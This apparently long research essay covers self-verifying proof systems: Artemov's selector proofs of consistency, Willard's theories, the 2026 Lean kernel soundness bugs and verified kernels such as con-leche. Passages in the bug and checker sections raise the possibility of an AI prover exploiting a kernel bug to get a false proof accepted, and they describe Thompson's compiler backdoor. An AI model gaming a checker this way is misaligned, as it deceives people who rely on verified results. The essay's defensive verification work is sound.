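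These results need strong assumptions about what the agent knows. One is, in effect, that the agent makes no mistake about what its future self will judge best. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a research note, allows an error of size ε and finds that it carries through to the final result without growing. The agent might still gain up to ε by changing itself in a way that the original theorem rules out. The obstacle would disappear only if the error shrank towards zero as the agent learned, for all the self-modifications it might consider.

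Current systems that rewrite themselves mostly don't use proofs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, replaces its own code only after proving that the new code will do better. Some contributors to *AI reflection problem* doubted that it would ever find such a proof in a complicated environment. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and keep the versions that score well on software engineering benchmarks. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the method requires no proof. But Wang and colleagues found that a version's benchmark score poorly predicts how good its later versions will be, so they judge each version by the performance of its descendants. This is a better estimate, but it still relies on test results and gives no guarantee about untested descendants.

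## The claim that arithmetic can prove its own consistency

Most logicians take Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to mean that Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove its own consistency. Sergei Artemov, of the City University of New York, has argued since 2019 that it can. He accepts that PA, if consistent, does not prove the sentence Con(PA), but he denies that this sentence expresses what consistency means. He also concludes that no logical barrier prevents a theorem prover from verifying itself.

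### Artemov's argument

Con(PA) is the sentence that no x encodes a proof of 0 = 1, and in a model of PA, x ranges over every object in the model. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), the sentence is false in some model, and that model contains an object c that counts as a proof of 0 = 1. Like the supposed contradiction in ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), c lies beyond the ordinary natural numbers, so it does not encode any list of formulas that a person or machine could write down. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov calls objects like c "junk proof codes".

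Artemov's next premise is that David Hilbert, in seeking consistency proofs, was concerned with actual derivations, which are finite. Artemov (2024) points out in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* that Hilbert's method started from a given derivation and transformed it into a special form. A separate argument had to show that the transformation always worked and that no derivation in the special form could prove a contradiction.

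Artemov therefore represents consistency by an infinite series of sentences: "0 is not a proof of 0 = 1", "1 is not a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. PA already proves each of them by calculation, so adding them all as axioms would not strengthen it, whereas adding Con(PA) would. In his view, people who conclude that PA cannot prove its own consistency because it cannot prove Con(PA) have replaced the consistency claim with a stronger one.

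It remains to say what proving an infinite series means. Proving each sentence separately is not enough, because our reason for thinking that PA proves them all might depend on something outside PA, such as the truth of its axioms. Artemov requires a selector proof, which has two parts:

- The selector is a computable function s that, given n, returns a PA proof of the nth sentence.
- The verifier is a single PA proof that s succeeds for every n.

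He argues that mathematicians routinely use selector proofs without naming them. Complete induction is the principle that if a property holds of x whenever it holds of every smaller number, then it holds of all numbers. No single sentence of PA states this for every formula φ. Textbooks instead give a method for deriving it for any given φ, which is to apply ordinary induction to "φ holds of every number below x".

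Another example uses Tω, the union of the theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, which are built from PA by repeatedly adding an axiom that the previous theory is consistent. Any derivation in Tω uses finitely many axioms, so it is a derivation in some Tₙ. The axiom Con(Tₙ) of Tω implies that this derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Artemov counts this as a proof in Tω that Tω is consistent, although Tω does not prove Con(Tω).

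### Building the selector

PA has no extra consistency axioms to cite, so Artemov uses its partial truth predicates, the formulas Trueₙ that define truth for sentences of limited complexity. Given a derivation d, the selector works as follows:

1. Find an n large enough for Trueₙ to cover every line of d.
2. For each axiom in d, write a PA proof that the axiom satisfies Trueₙ.
3. Go through the other lines in order. For each one, write a PA proof that it satisfies Trueₙ because the lines it follows from do.
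4. Add a PA proof that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trueₙ.
5. Conclude that 0 = 1 is not a line of d, so d is not a proof of 0 = 1.

If a number does not encode a derivation at all, a calculation shows this. Every step is mechanical, and PA can prove that the procedure always produces a valid proof. PA therefore proves:

for every x, s(x) is a PA proof of "x is not a proof of 0 = 1".

A selector that reads the last line of d and reports that it is not 0 = 1 would work for every number if PA is consistent. But PA cannot verify that selector, because proving that the last line is never 0 = 1 means proving Con(PA). Artemov's selector avoids this problem because it does not depend on how d ends. If d did end in 0 = 1, s(d) would still be a valid PA proof, but its conclusion would be false.

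Removing the words "s(x) is a PA proof of" from the sentence above would give Con(PA). We can do this for any particular number by explicit reflection, because we can compute the proof and check it. Doing it for all x at once requires a reflection principle that PA lacks. In the model containing c, s(c) also does not code an actual proof, so it does not rule out c as a proof of a contradiction.

The proofs that s returns also use more and more of PA's induction axioms as the lines of d become more complex. In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) calls a selector proof "compact" if all the proofs it returns draw on one finite list of axioms. Elijah Gadsby observed that a compact selector proof of "φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), …" always gives an ordinary PA proof of "φ(x) for every x". This is because PA can prove reflection for any finite list of its own axioms. A compact selector proof of consistency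 would therefore give a PA proof of Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out. Artemov concludes that the theorem rules out only compact proofs of consistency.

### How far selector proofs reach

Selector proofs add no theorems to PA. If PA has a selector proof of a series, each sentence in the series has an ordinary PA proof.

Selector proofs in PA also cannot establish the consistency of much stronger theories. In February 2019, Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently pointed out to Artemov that PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. Gadsby explains why in *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025), using a result he credits to Aleksandar Ignjatović: PA selector-proves the consistency of a theory W exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then W is consistent".

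To see one direction, suppose PA has a selector proof for W, but some number k encodes a contradiction in W. PA proves by calculation that k encodes a contradiction, and the selector supplies a PA proof that it does not, so PA is inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that if PA is consistent, W is too. If W were PA + Con(PA), then PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second theorem.

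Many well-known statements that PA cannot prove, such as Goodstein's theorem, have selector proofs in PA. Selector proofs can also help show that one theory is consistent if another is. Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov used one to show that if PA is consistent, then so is PA plus "slow consistency", a weakened consistency sentence that PA does not prove.

Gadsby measures how far selector proofs go beyond ordinary ones by comparing both with infinite proofs that use the ω-rule. Such a proof is a tree with infinitely many branches wherever the rule applies, and logicians measure its height with ordinals. If we consider only trees that do not use lemmas, the comparison is exact:

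- PA proves a sentence when it can verify that some program describes a tree for that sentence, with a height bounded by a particular ordinal below ε₀.
- PA selector-proves "φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), …" when it can verify such a tree for "φ(x) for every x" with height at most ε₀.

The second bound is higher because the ordinary proof of each φ(n) becomes a tree of height below ε₀, and these heights may approach ε₀ as n grows. Joining all the trees with a final use of the ω-rule gives a tree of height ε₀. Gadsby also considers a function F that grows faster than every function that PA can prove to be defined for all inputs. PA has a selector proof that F(x) is always defined, but no selector proof that F(F(x)) is always defined.

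### Objections and replies

The most damaging objection is that an inconsistent theory would also have a selector proof of its consistency. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Heck (2019) showed that, for any theory T containing Robinson arithmetic, a fairly weak theory of arithmetic can prove that T proves "n is not a proof of 0 = 1 in T" for every number n. This holds even if T is PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. Either T is consistent and proves each of these sentences by calculation, or T is inconsistent and proves everything.

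Artemov replied that Heck had analysed the claim that suitable proofs exist, which Artemov had never regarded as a consistency proof. But the same two cases also define a selector, which *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) uses for every theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. If x is not a proof of 0 = 1, the selector outputs the calculation that shows this. If x is such a proof, the selector extends it to a proof of "x is not a proof of 0 = 1", since anything follows from 0 = 1.

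Artemov (2020), in *The Provability of Consistency*, had already described and rejected this selector, because in the second case it returns a "fake proof". He says a genuine consistency proof for T needs both an ordinary mathematical argument that T is consistent and a formalization in T confirming that the argument uses no outside principles. An inconsistent theory can have the formalization but not a correct argument.

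Deciding whether a selector reflects a genuine argument takes informal judgement, but Artemov replies that the usual view relies on judgement too. Under J. Barkley Rosser's notion of proof, for example, a proof of φ counts only if no smaller number encodes a proof of not-φ. PA proves that 0 = 1 has no proof in this sense, yet logicians agree that this does not establish PA's consistency.

This reply does not defend the formal part of the proof, because the selector with partial truth predicates also works for inconsistent theories. Artemov's 2024 paper applies it to any theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA, and the construction does not require the theory to be consistent. Let T be PA with the axiom 0 = 1, and let d be the one-line derivation that states this axiom. T proves that the line satisfies Trueₙ, because T proves 0 = 1. T also proves that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trueₙ,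 and therefore that 0 = 1 is not a line of d. The selector returns a valid T proof of a false statement, and the verifier is still correct. Only the ordinary mathematical argument distinguishes PA from T, and it relies on the axioms of the theory in question. Artemov acknowledges that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust the theory.

Another objection is that PA already proved every sentence in the series, so nothing has changed. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, considered it tenable to accept a proof schema as a proof of consistency, but said logicians had long known about this option. Grobner traces much of the mathematics to Pavel Pudlák's 1986 results on short proofs of "there is no contradiction of length at most m".

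Artemov answers that a single verified procedure is more than a collection of separate proofs, and he is right that the two differ. If PA is 1-consistent, it proves every sentence in the series "n is not a proof that PA is inconsistent", for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, but by Kurahashi and Sinclaire's observation it has no selector proof of the series. Grobner therefore places selector proofs between checking instances one at a time and proving a reflection principle.

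The third objection is that consistency is the general claim that no proof ends in a contradiction, and the series never makes that claim in one sentence. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that PA can prove that consistency is equivalent to the series. To formalize this, he writes "every sentence in the series is true" as a sentence of arithmetic. But his proof shows that PA proves this sentence equivalent to Con(PA), the sentence he wanted to avoid, so PA does not prove it.

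The formal "for every" covers junk codes in every general theorem of PA, including the one about the verifier in his own proof, so he can't use this as an objection to Con(PA) alone. We normally read PA's sentences as being about the natural numbers, and on that reading Con(PA) is true exactly when no actual proof ends in 0 = 1. The model containing c shows that PA's axioms are too weak to prove the sentence, not that the sentence has the wrong meaning. The comparison with complete induction doesn't help him either, because mathematicians prove complete induction one formula at a time only because PA has no single sentence for it, and PA has one for consistency.

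### What a user of a checker would learn

Artemov (2026), in *Two Models of Consistency*, says the practical benefit is that we have to take less on trust. Believing that a theory is consistent used to require trusting infinitely many derivations, he says, but now we only have to check one certificate, with an independent checker if necessary. He concludes that this removes a perceived barrier to theorem provers and AI systems that verify themselves.

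A company might sell a prover for a theory T and supply a selector and verifier as a certificate of T's consistency. If the verifier passes a checker the customer trusts, that is no evidence that T is consistent, because an inconsistent T would also have a certificate that passes. With T in place of both theories in Gadsby's equivalence, the certificate establishes only that if T is consistent, then T is consistent.

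The selector is no more useful for a single derivation. If the prover outputs d, the customer can compute s(d) to get a T proof that d does not end in 0 = 1, but reading the last line of d is quicker and requires no trust in T.

Artemov suggests using his result in program verification. Suppose PA proves that every number passes some mechanical test. By the usual argument for Π1 sentences, if a number failed, there would be a PA proof k of 0 = 1. According to Artemov, the selector proof rules out k. But if k existed, the selector would still return a valid PA proof of "k is not a proof of 0 = 1", and that sentence would be false. To rule out k, we have to believe what PA proves, and if we believe that, we can accept the original theorem directly.

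Selector proofs also do not remove the Löbian obstacle for an agent that acts only on proofs in T. T does have a selector proof of the series "if p is a T proof that action b is safe, then b is safe", where p and b are particular codes. But the agent needs the general statement for every p and b, which selector proofs do not supply. A new rule could let the agent infer a general statement from a selector proof of its instances, but applying that rule to Artemov's result would immediately yield Con(PA), so adopting it means accepting a stronger theory.

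A mathematician who already accepts PA still learns from Artemov's construction that PA's own axioms are enough to show, for each derivation in PA, that it does not end in a contradiction.

### Willard's self-verifying systems

Dan Willard instead kept a single general sentence for consistency and weakened the arithmetic. Starting in 1993, he constructed theories whose axioms include, in effect, "there is no proof of a contradiction from these axioms, including this one". Adding such an axiom to PA would produce an inconsistent theory, by Gödel's second theorem. Willard's theories stay consistent because they are too weak to carry out Gödel's argument.

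Some theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency can prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two numbers have a product. They can still express "x times y is z" and prove facts about products that exist. Multiplication produces large numbers much faster than addition does. Doubling the number 2 ten times gives 2,048, which has 12 binary digits, while squaring it ten times gives a number with 1,025. Gödel's argument needs the theory to prove that whenever p is a proof, there is another proof, with a much larger code, that p is a proof. Unless the theory can prove that products always exist, it cannot show that there are always numbers large enough to serve as these codes.

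The kind of proof also matters. These theories with addition rule out contradictions derived by semantic tableaux, a method in which a proof cannot establish a lemma and then use it. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) notes that the consistency axiom changes meaning fundamentally if "φ or not φ" becomes a logical axiom instead of a theorem. With that axiom, a proof can split into cases on any sentence φ, which has much the same effect as using φ as a lemma. Willard regards his results and Artemov's as compatible, since neither he nor Artemov claims a full exception to Gödel's theorem.

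A checker for one of Willard's theories could certify the theory's consistency in one line, by citing the axiom that asserts it. This would not reassure a doubtful user, because an inconsistent theory could include such an axiom too. The reason to believe the axiom is Willard's separate proof that the theory is consistent, which uses mathematics the theory lacks. The checker would also be much weaker than one for PA. Without the totality of multiplication, it could not certify that a program that squares its input always returns an answer, which PA proves by a short induction.

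## Bugs in checkers and checkers that have been proved correct

A checker can accept a proof of a false statement because its theory is unsound or because its program does not follow the theory. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, was unsound. It had a type of all types, which belonged to itself, and Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it. Any checker that followed the theory correctly would accept Girard's proof, so the only remedy was to change the theory's rules.

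Programming mistakes are easier to repair. Developers can fix the program, rerun it on old proofs and see whether any fail. In the summer of 2026, people using AI models found several such mistakes in Lean's kernel. By October, Lean came with a kernel whose consistency proof rules out such mistakes, given an assumption about set theory.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

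Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of `False`, the proposition that should have no proof, and so showed that the kernel was at fault. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of his report, according to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The bug was in the code for nested inductive types, which are types whose objects contain collections of objects of the same type. Here is a harmless example, followed by an equivalent pair of types without nesting:

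```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node (children : List Tree)

mutual
inductive PlainTree where
  | node (children : Forest)
inductive Forest where
  | empty
  | add (first : PlainTree) (rest : Forest)
end
```

The kernel translates definitions like `Tree` into definitions like the pair below it. During the translation, it failed to check one part of certain unusual definitions. De Moura describes this as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Lean's usual front end does check that part, so only a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel could trigger the bug. De Moura rejected suggestions to restrict such programs, because the kernel should not depend on untrusted software to block bad definitions.

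The "disproof" also passed nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but the version used was out of date and lacked a different check. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them.

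Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in the official kernel, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the fixes released on 10 August, including five for soundness bugs and one for a possible soundness bug. Only two of the five soundness bugs, including the one behind the Collatz "disproof", affected users of comparator, which checks an exported proof in a separate process. Users who also ran an independent checker were protected from both.

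Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that bug discoveries also spiked briefly in 2026 in proof assistants other than Lean. Rocq's kernel had already had several soundness bugs in how it handled recursive functions defined by pattern matching.

A bug outside the kernel can make a proof checker appear to accept an invalid proof. For example, in September, Marc Ilunga of the security company Trail of Bits was using GPT-5.6 to review code when he found a bug in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The bug was in a low-level routine for extracting pieces of text. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows that it could make Lean's editor display check marks beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long.

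These discoveries raised the worry that an AI system asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead of finding one. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try this unless someone had explicitly asked it to, and he dismissed the apparent examples as publicity stunts. He works on Lean's checkers, so he is well placed to hear of such cases, but he would not have heard of an exploit that nobody detected.

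### What a second checker adds

Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing a proof for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and having it break down when the first one does.

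De Moura's account, published two days later, gives counterexamples, because nanoda caught every mistake Selsam found. But Selsam was looking for bugs, whereas the Collatz "disproof" was a published result that a user might have believed, and the second checker did not help in that case until someone updated it.

How strongly agreement between checkers supports a proof depends on how the proof was produced. Suppose two kernels each wrongly accept one in a thousand faulty proofs, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the faults are accidental, both kernels will accept only about one faulty proof in a million. This calculation doesn't apply when a person or AI system searches for a proof that both kernels will accept. The Collatz "disproof" combined the two bugs by using an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and the old version of nanoda accepted. Requiring both kernels to accept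 a proof still makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs a bug in the current version of each.

Checkers that share code can share mistakes. Lean4lean, Carneiro's kernel written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because he had ported the treatment of inductive types from the official C++ code. All Lean checkers also implement Lean's theory, even if their code is different. Breitner counts 36 of them in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers and tests. If the theory were inconsistent, all 36 could correctly accept the same proof of `False`. They would also all check the wrong proof if the program that exports proofs from Lean wrote out something other than what was in the source file.

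Paulson's alternative is to keep the kernel small. Set theory and higher-order logic assume only a few principles, and Isabelle's developers used those principles to construct recursive data types and functions outside the kernel. A mistake in such a construction could not lead to a false theorem, because the kernel would reject it. Lean and Rocq instead build rules for these types into their kernels, which is where many of the bugs have been.

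Breitner has since shown that much of this construction is possible in Lean. In August, he released a tool that rebuilds any inductive type from five basic ones, including equality, pairs and the natural numbers, and proves that the rebuilt type satisfies the expected rules. The official kernel still has built-in rules for all inductive types, but the tool could help people who want to verify a simpler kernel.

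### A Lean kernel with a consistency proof

In his first attempt at a more reliable checker, Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step in a small formal system for set theory. This did not involve proving the checker itself correct. Whenever the checker simplified a Lean expression e to e′, it had to prove that [e] = [e′], where [e] is the set that represents e. Whenever it found that e had type t, it had to prove that [e] is a member of [t].

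For example, Lean simplifies `(fun x => x + 1) 2` to `2 + 1`. In set theory, the function is the set of pairs (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on, so looking up 2 gives 3, the value of 2 + 1. But the modified checker first had to establish that the set was a function and that 2 was in its domain. Breitner called such extra work a "certification tax". After a few weeks, the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

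The kernel he released instead, con-leche, comes with one general proof about the program, so it does not have to produce a proof for each step. This applies computational reflection to the kernel itself. De Moura reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. On all of Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

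An environment is the list of all definitions, axioms and theorems a checker has accepted so far. Claude proved that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, based on Carneiro's model of Lean. A false proposition is the empty set in that model, so con-leche never accepts a proof of `False`.

The theorem does not guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof. A checker that rejected everything would also satisfy it, so tests on large libraries such as Mathlib are still useful.

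### Why the proof needs an assumption

The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. In Carneiro's work, this theory is ZFC with the list of axioms about inaccessible cardinals.

Lean's theory T cannot prove that con-leche never accepts a proof of `False` without some such assumption, unless T is inconsistent. If T can prove that con-leche, given enough time and memory, accepts every valid proof in T, then a proof of the result in T would also give a proof of T's consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T has no such proof if it is consistent.

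The argument would not apply to a version of con-leche that accepted only proofs with at most ten universes. Lean can build a model of that part of its theory, so it could prove the restricted checker consistent without extra assumptions. But if that part of the theory is consistent, the proof must use more than ten universes, so the restricted checker could not check the proof of its own correctness.

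Someone could also avoid the assumption by writing a checker that refuses any file containing a proof of `False`. It would be trivial to prove that this checker never accepts such a file. But if Lean's theory were inconsistent, the checker would still accept a proof of Goldbach's conjecture in one file and a proof of its negation in another. Like Artemov's selector proofs, the result would be correct but give no reason to trust the theory. Con-leche's theorem is more informative because an accepted file must have a model.

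A user of con-leche therefore has to believe slightly more than that T is consistent. Adding the assumption to T as an axiom gives a stronger theory, which proves that con-leche never accepts a proof of `False`. That claim is a Π1 sentence, since we can test any given file by running con-leche on it, so it is true if the stronger theory is consistent. This doesn't reassure anyone who doubts Lean's axioms, but someone who accepts them and worries only that a programmer has implemented them wrongly now has a proof that con-leche's algorithm is free of such mistakes.

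Con-leche's proof was checked by the official Lean kernel, whose bugs prompted the work. The theorem could be wrong only if the proof contained an error that a remaining bug in that kernel happened to let through, or if Claude had deliberately exploited such a bug. Anyone worried about this can also check the proof with nanoda. Checking it with con-leche would add little, because a faulty con-leche might accept a faulty proof of its own correctness.

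### Con-ron and lean4lean

Con-leche's theorem is about the program as written in Lean. The computer runs machine code that Lean's compiler produces from that program, and the machine code also relies on Lean's runtime and its library for large whole numbers. A mistake in the compiler, runtime or library could make the running program accept a proof that the program as written would reject.

To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Con-ron depends on the same set theory as con-leche, so running both does not test the assumption behind the theorem. But con-ron uses a different compiler and runtime. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the two compilers or the two runtimes share a mistake, so a proof that passes both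 kernels is unlikely to have exploited such a mistake.

Carneiro has been verifying lean4lean for several years. It was the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one, and he found that it ran 20% to 50% slower than the official checker. In August 2026, his consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura thinks finishing the proof would have exposed the bug. In October he thought the verification would take a few more months, and in December Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the theoretical part, though nobody had published it.

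Verifying Lean4lean is still valuable now that con-leche exists. Lean4lean follows the official kernel's C++ code closely, so a mistake in the official algorithm would probably show up in the process. Con-leche's proof is no evidence that the official kernel is correct.

### Rechecking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

When Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, Lean users had a verified kernel ready to try on it. The exported proof was a 62-gigabyte file. By that evening, Sutherland had results from several checkers:

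| Checker | Result on the first day |
|---|---|
| nanoda | accepted the export in about 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | declined to check the proof |
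| official kernel, on the export | still running |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they did not support one of its inductive types. Declining for this reason is not evidence for or against a proof. The newer con-leche, which supports the type, accepted the proof in its verified mode. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that the official kernel and con-ron had checked the export too. Dozens of people had also compiled the source code and obtained the same export.

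Checking the export separately was important because Alpöge's code used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the runtime bug that Ilunga found. Sutherland's instructions for con-leche use Lean 4.36.0, which does not have the bug. Con-leche also confirmed that the theorems in the export matched those in the challenge file. Its consistency theorem does not guarantee this match, because an environment can have a model without containing the theorem a user wants.

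The communities said that con-leche and con-ron addressed concerns that the proof might exploit a flaw in Lean's logic. This is right as long as the assumption about set theory holds. For the Riemann hypothesis, consistency is enough, because it is equivalent to a Π1 sentence. For the twin prime conjecture, a reader would also need to believe what the set theory proves about numbers, as in Bresolin and Mamino's example.

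### Earlier verified checkers

Researchers had verified checkers for other systems long before con-leche. Some of their proofs are about a theory's rules, while others also cover the program or even the machine code.

| System | Where the proof was done | What it covers | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | HOL Light | rules and a model of the kernel, without definitions | a type large enough to model the logic |
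| Milawa | HOL4 | rules, program and machine code | no extra logical axiom |
| Candle | HOL4 | rules, program and machine code | a suitable universe of sets |
| MetaCoq | Rocq | a type checker for Rocq's core theory | simplifying a well-typed expression always ends |
| HOL in HOL | Isabelle/HOL | rules only | the axioms of ZFC |
| con-leche | Lean | rules and program | consistency of the set theory in its model |

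HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic with a kernel of only a few hundred lines. In 2006, Harrison gave two consistency proofs for its logic. The first leaves out the axiom of infinity, and ordinary HOL Light can carry it out because the remaining rules have a model made of finite sets. The second includes the axiom, and Harrison had to extend HOL Light with a new axiom that supplies a larger type to prove it. He verified a detailed model of the kernel, not the actual program, and did not cover the rules for introducing new definitions.

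Milawa, the prover that lets users replace its own checker, has a logic for reasoning about recursive functions on finite data. This logic is weaker than HOL4's higher-order logic, which is strong enough to prove Milawa's rules sound. Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis therefore proved in HOL4, without extending its logic, that Milawa's theorems are true. They also proved that the machine code running Milawa implements its rules, assuming that their formal description of the processor was accurate.

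Candle is a version of HOL Light written in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, so its correctness theorem extends to the machine code. Machine Logic calls it the ultimate choice for users whose main concern is soundness. Candle and HOL4 implement essentially the same logic, so HOL4 cannot prove Candle consistent without an extra assumption. The theorem assumes that there is a universe of sets in which to interpret the logic.

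MetaCoq, now called MetaRocq, includes a verified type checker for the core of Rocq's theory. The checker's correctness proof assumes that simplifying any well-typed expression eventually ends, and it does not use a set-theoretic model. This assumption implies that the theory is consistent, because simplifying an axiom-free proof of `False` would end in a basic object of type `False`, and no such object exists. Rocq therefore cannot prove the assumption if its own theory is consistent.

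*HOL in HOL over a set-theoretic universe* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) uses Isabelle/HOL, and some drafts from Claude, to prove that a set of rules for higher-order logic is consistent. Benzmüller and Kirchner had already shown, in plain Isabelle/HOL, that the rules are consistent with an infinite list of axioms saying that the constants c₀, c₁, c₂, … are all different. A contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and any finite set of them is true in a large enough finite model.

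This method fails for the usual axiom of infinity, a single sentence that has no finite models. With this axiom, the rules amount to full higher-order logic, which cannot prove its own consistency. Benzmüller and Kirchner therefore added the ZFC axioms to Isabelle/HOL and built an infinite model from sets. In their model, the basic objects are the natural numbers, and each function type contains every function between the corresponding sets, so the axiom of choice also holds.

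A checker's correctness proof does not need an extra assumption if it uses a much stronger theory than the one the checker implements. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that Lean's theory proves ZF consistent with excluded middle as the only assumption. One could therefore verify a checker for ZF or HOL in Lean without adding an axiom, but the user would have to trust Lean's stronger theory instead.

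### Who checks the checker?

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that formal verification moves the need for trust rather than removing it. Fallible people wrote the kernel, and anyone who trusts its result must also trust the compiler that translated it and the operating system it runs on. Unless people can check every link in the chain, they write, the proof is no more than "a dogmatic assertion wrapped in a compiler script".

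In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles a computer's login program. It also adds the code for this trick whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The source code of both programs can then be clean, so reading it will not reveal the problem.

Not everything on DeMillo and Lipton's list belongs there. They include the AI model's reasoning, but a kernel checks a proof in the same way whatever reasoning produced it. They also attribute nanoda's failure on the Collatz "disproof" to blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, although the two had unrelated bugs. But they are right that a proof about a kernel does not cover everything beneath it. For con-leche, the position is as follows:

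| What could be wrong | Does con-leche's proof rule it out? | Other ways to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The checking algorithm | yes, under the assumption about set theory | compare with other kernels |
| The set theory | no | use weaker axioms |
| The kernel that checked con-leche's proof | no | recheck that proof with nanoda |
| The formal statement that con-leche is consistent | no | have experts read it |
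| Lean's compiler and runtime | no | run con-ron |
| The operating system and hardware | no | repeat the check on different machines |
| The exported file or the theorem in it | no | compare it with a trusted statement |

The remaining risks are not all equally serious. Uncertainty at one level does not make the whole check worthless, so it is not enough to support DeMillo and Lipton's conclusion. An attacker using Thompson's trick would have to tamper with both the Lean and Rust compilers to fool both con-leche and con-ron. A random hardware fault would go unnoticed only if it produced the same wrong verdict each time someone repeated the check on another machine. Lean also offers a version of its official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, whereas an ordinary program might continue and give a wrong answer.

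They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one false result in a shared library lets people derive any statement. This is a real danger if each project relies on earlier results without rechecking them. In the check of the Riemann proof, con-leche also checked the parts of Mathlib that the proof used, because the exported file included them. A false theorem that had entered Mathlib through an old kernel bug would therefore also have had to pass con-leche's check.

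Such complete checks may become harder to run as AI systems write more code. De Moura mentions a repository of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of using external kernels does not scale to that size. Lean's developers are working on more compact export files and incremental checking, which would recheck only what has changed. With incremental checking, users would also have to trust the stored results of earlier checks or rerun those checks from time to time.
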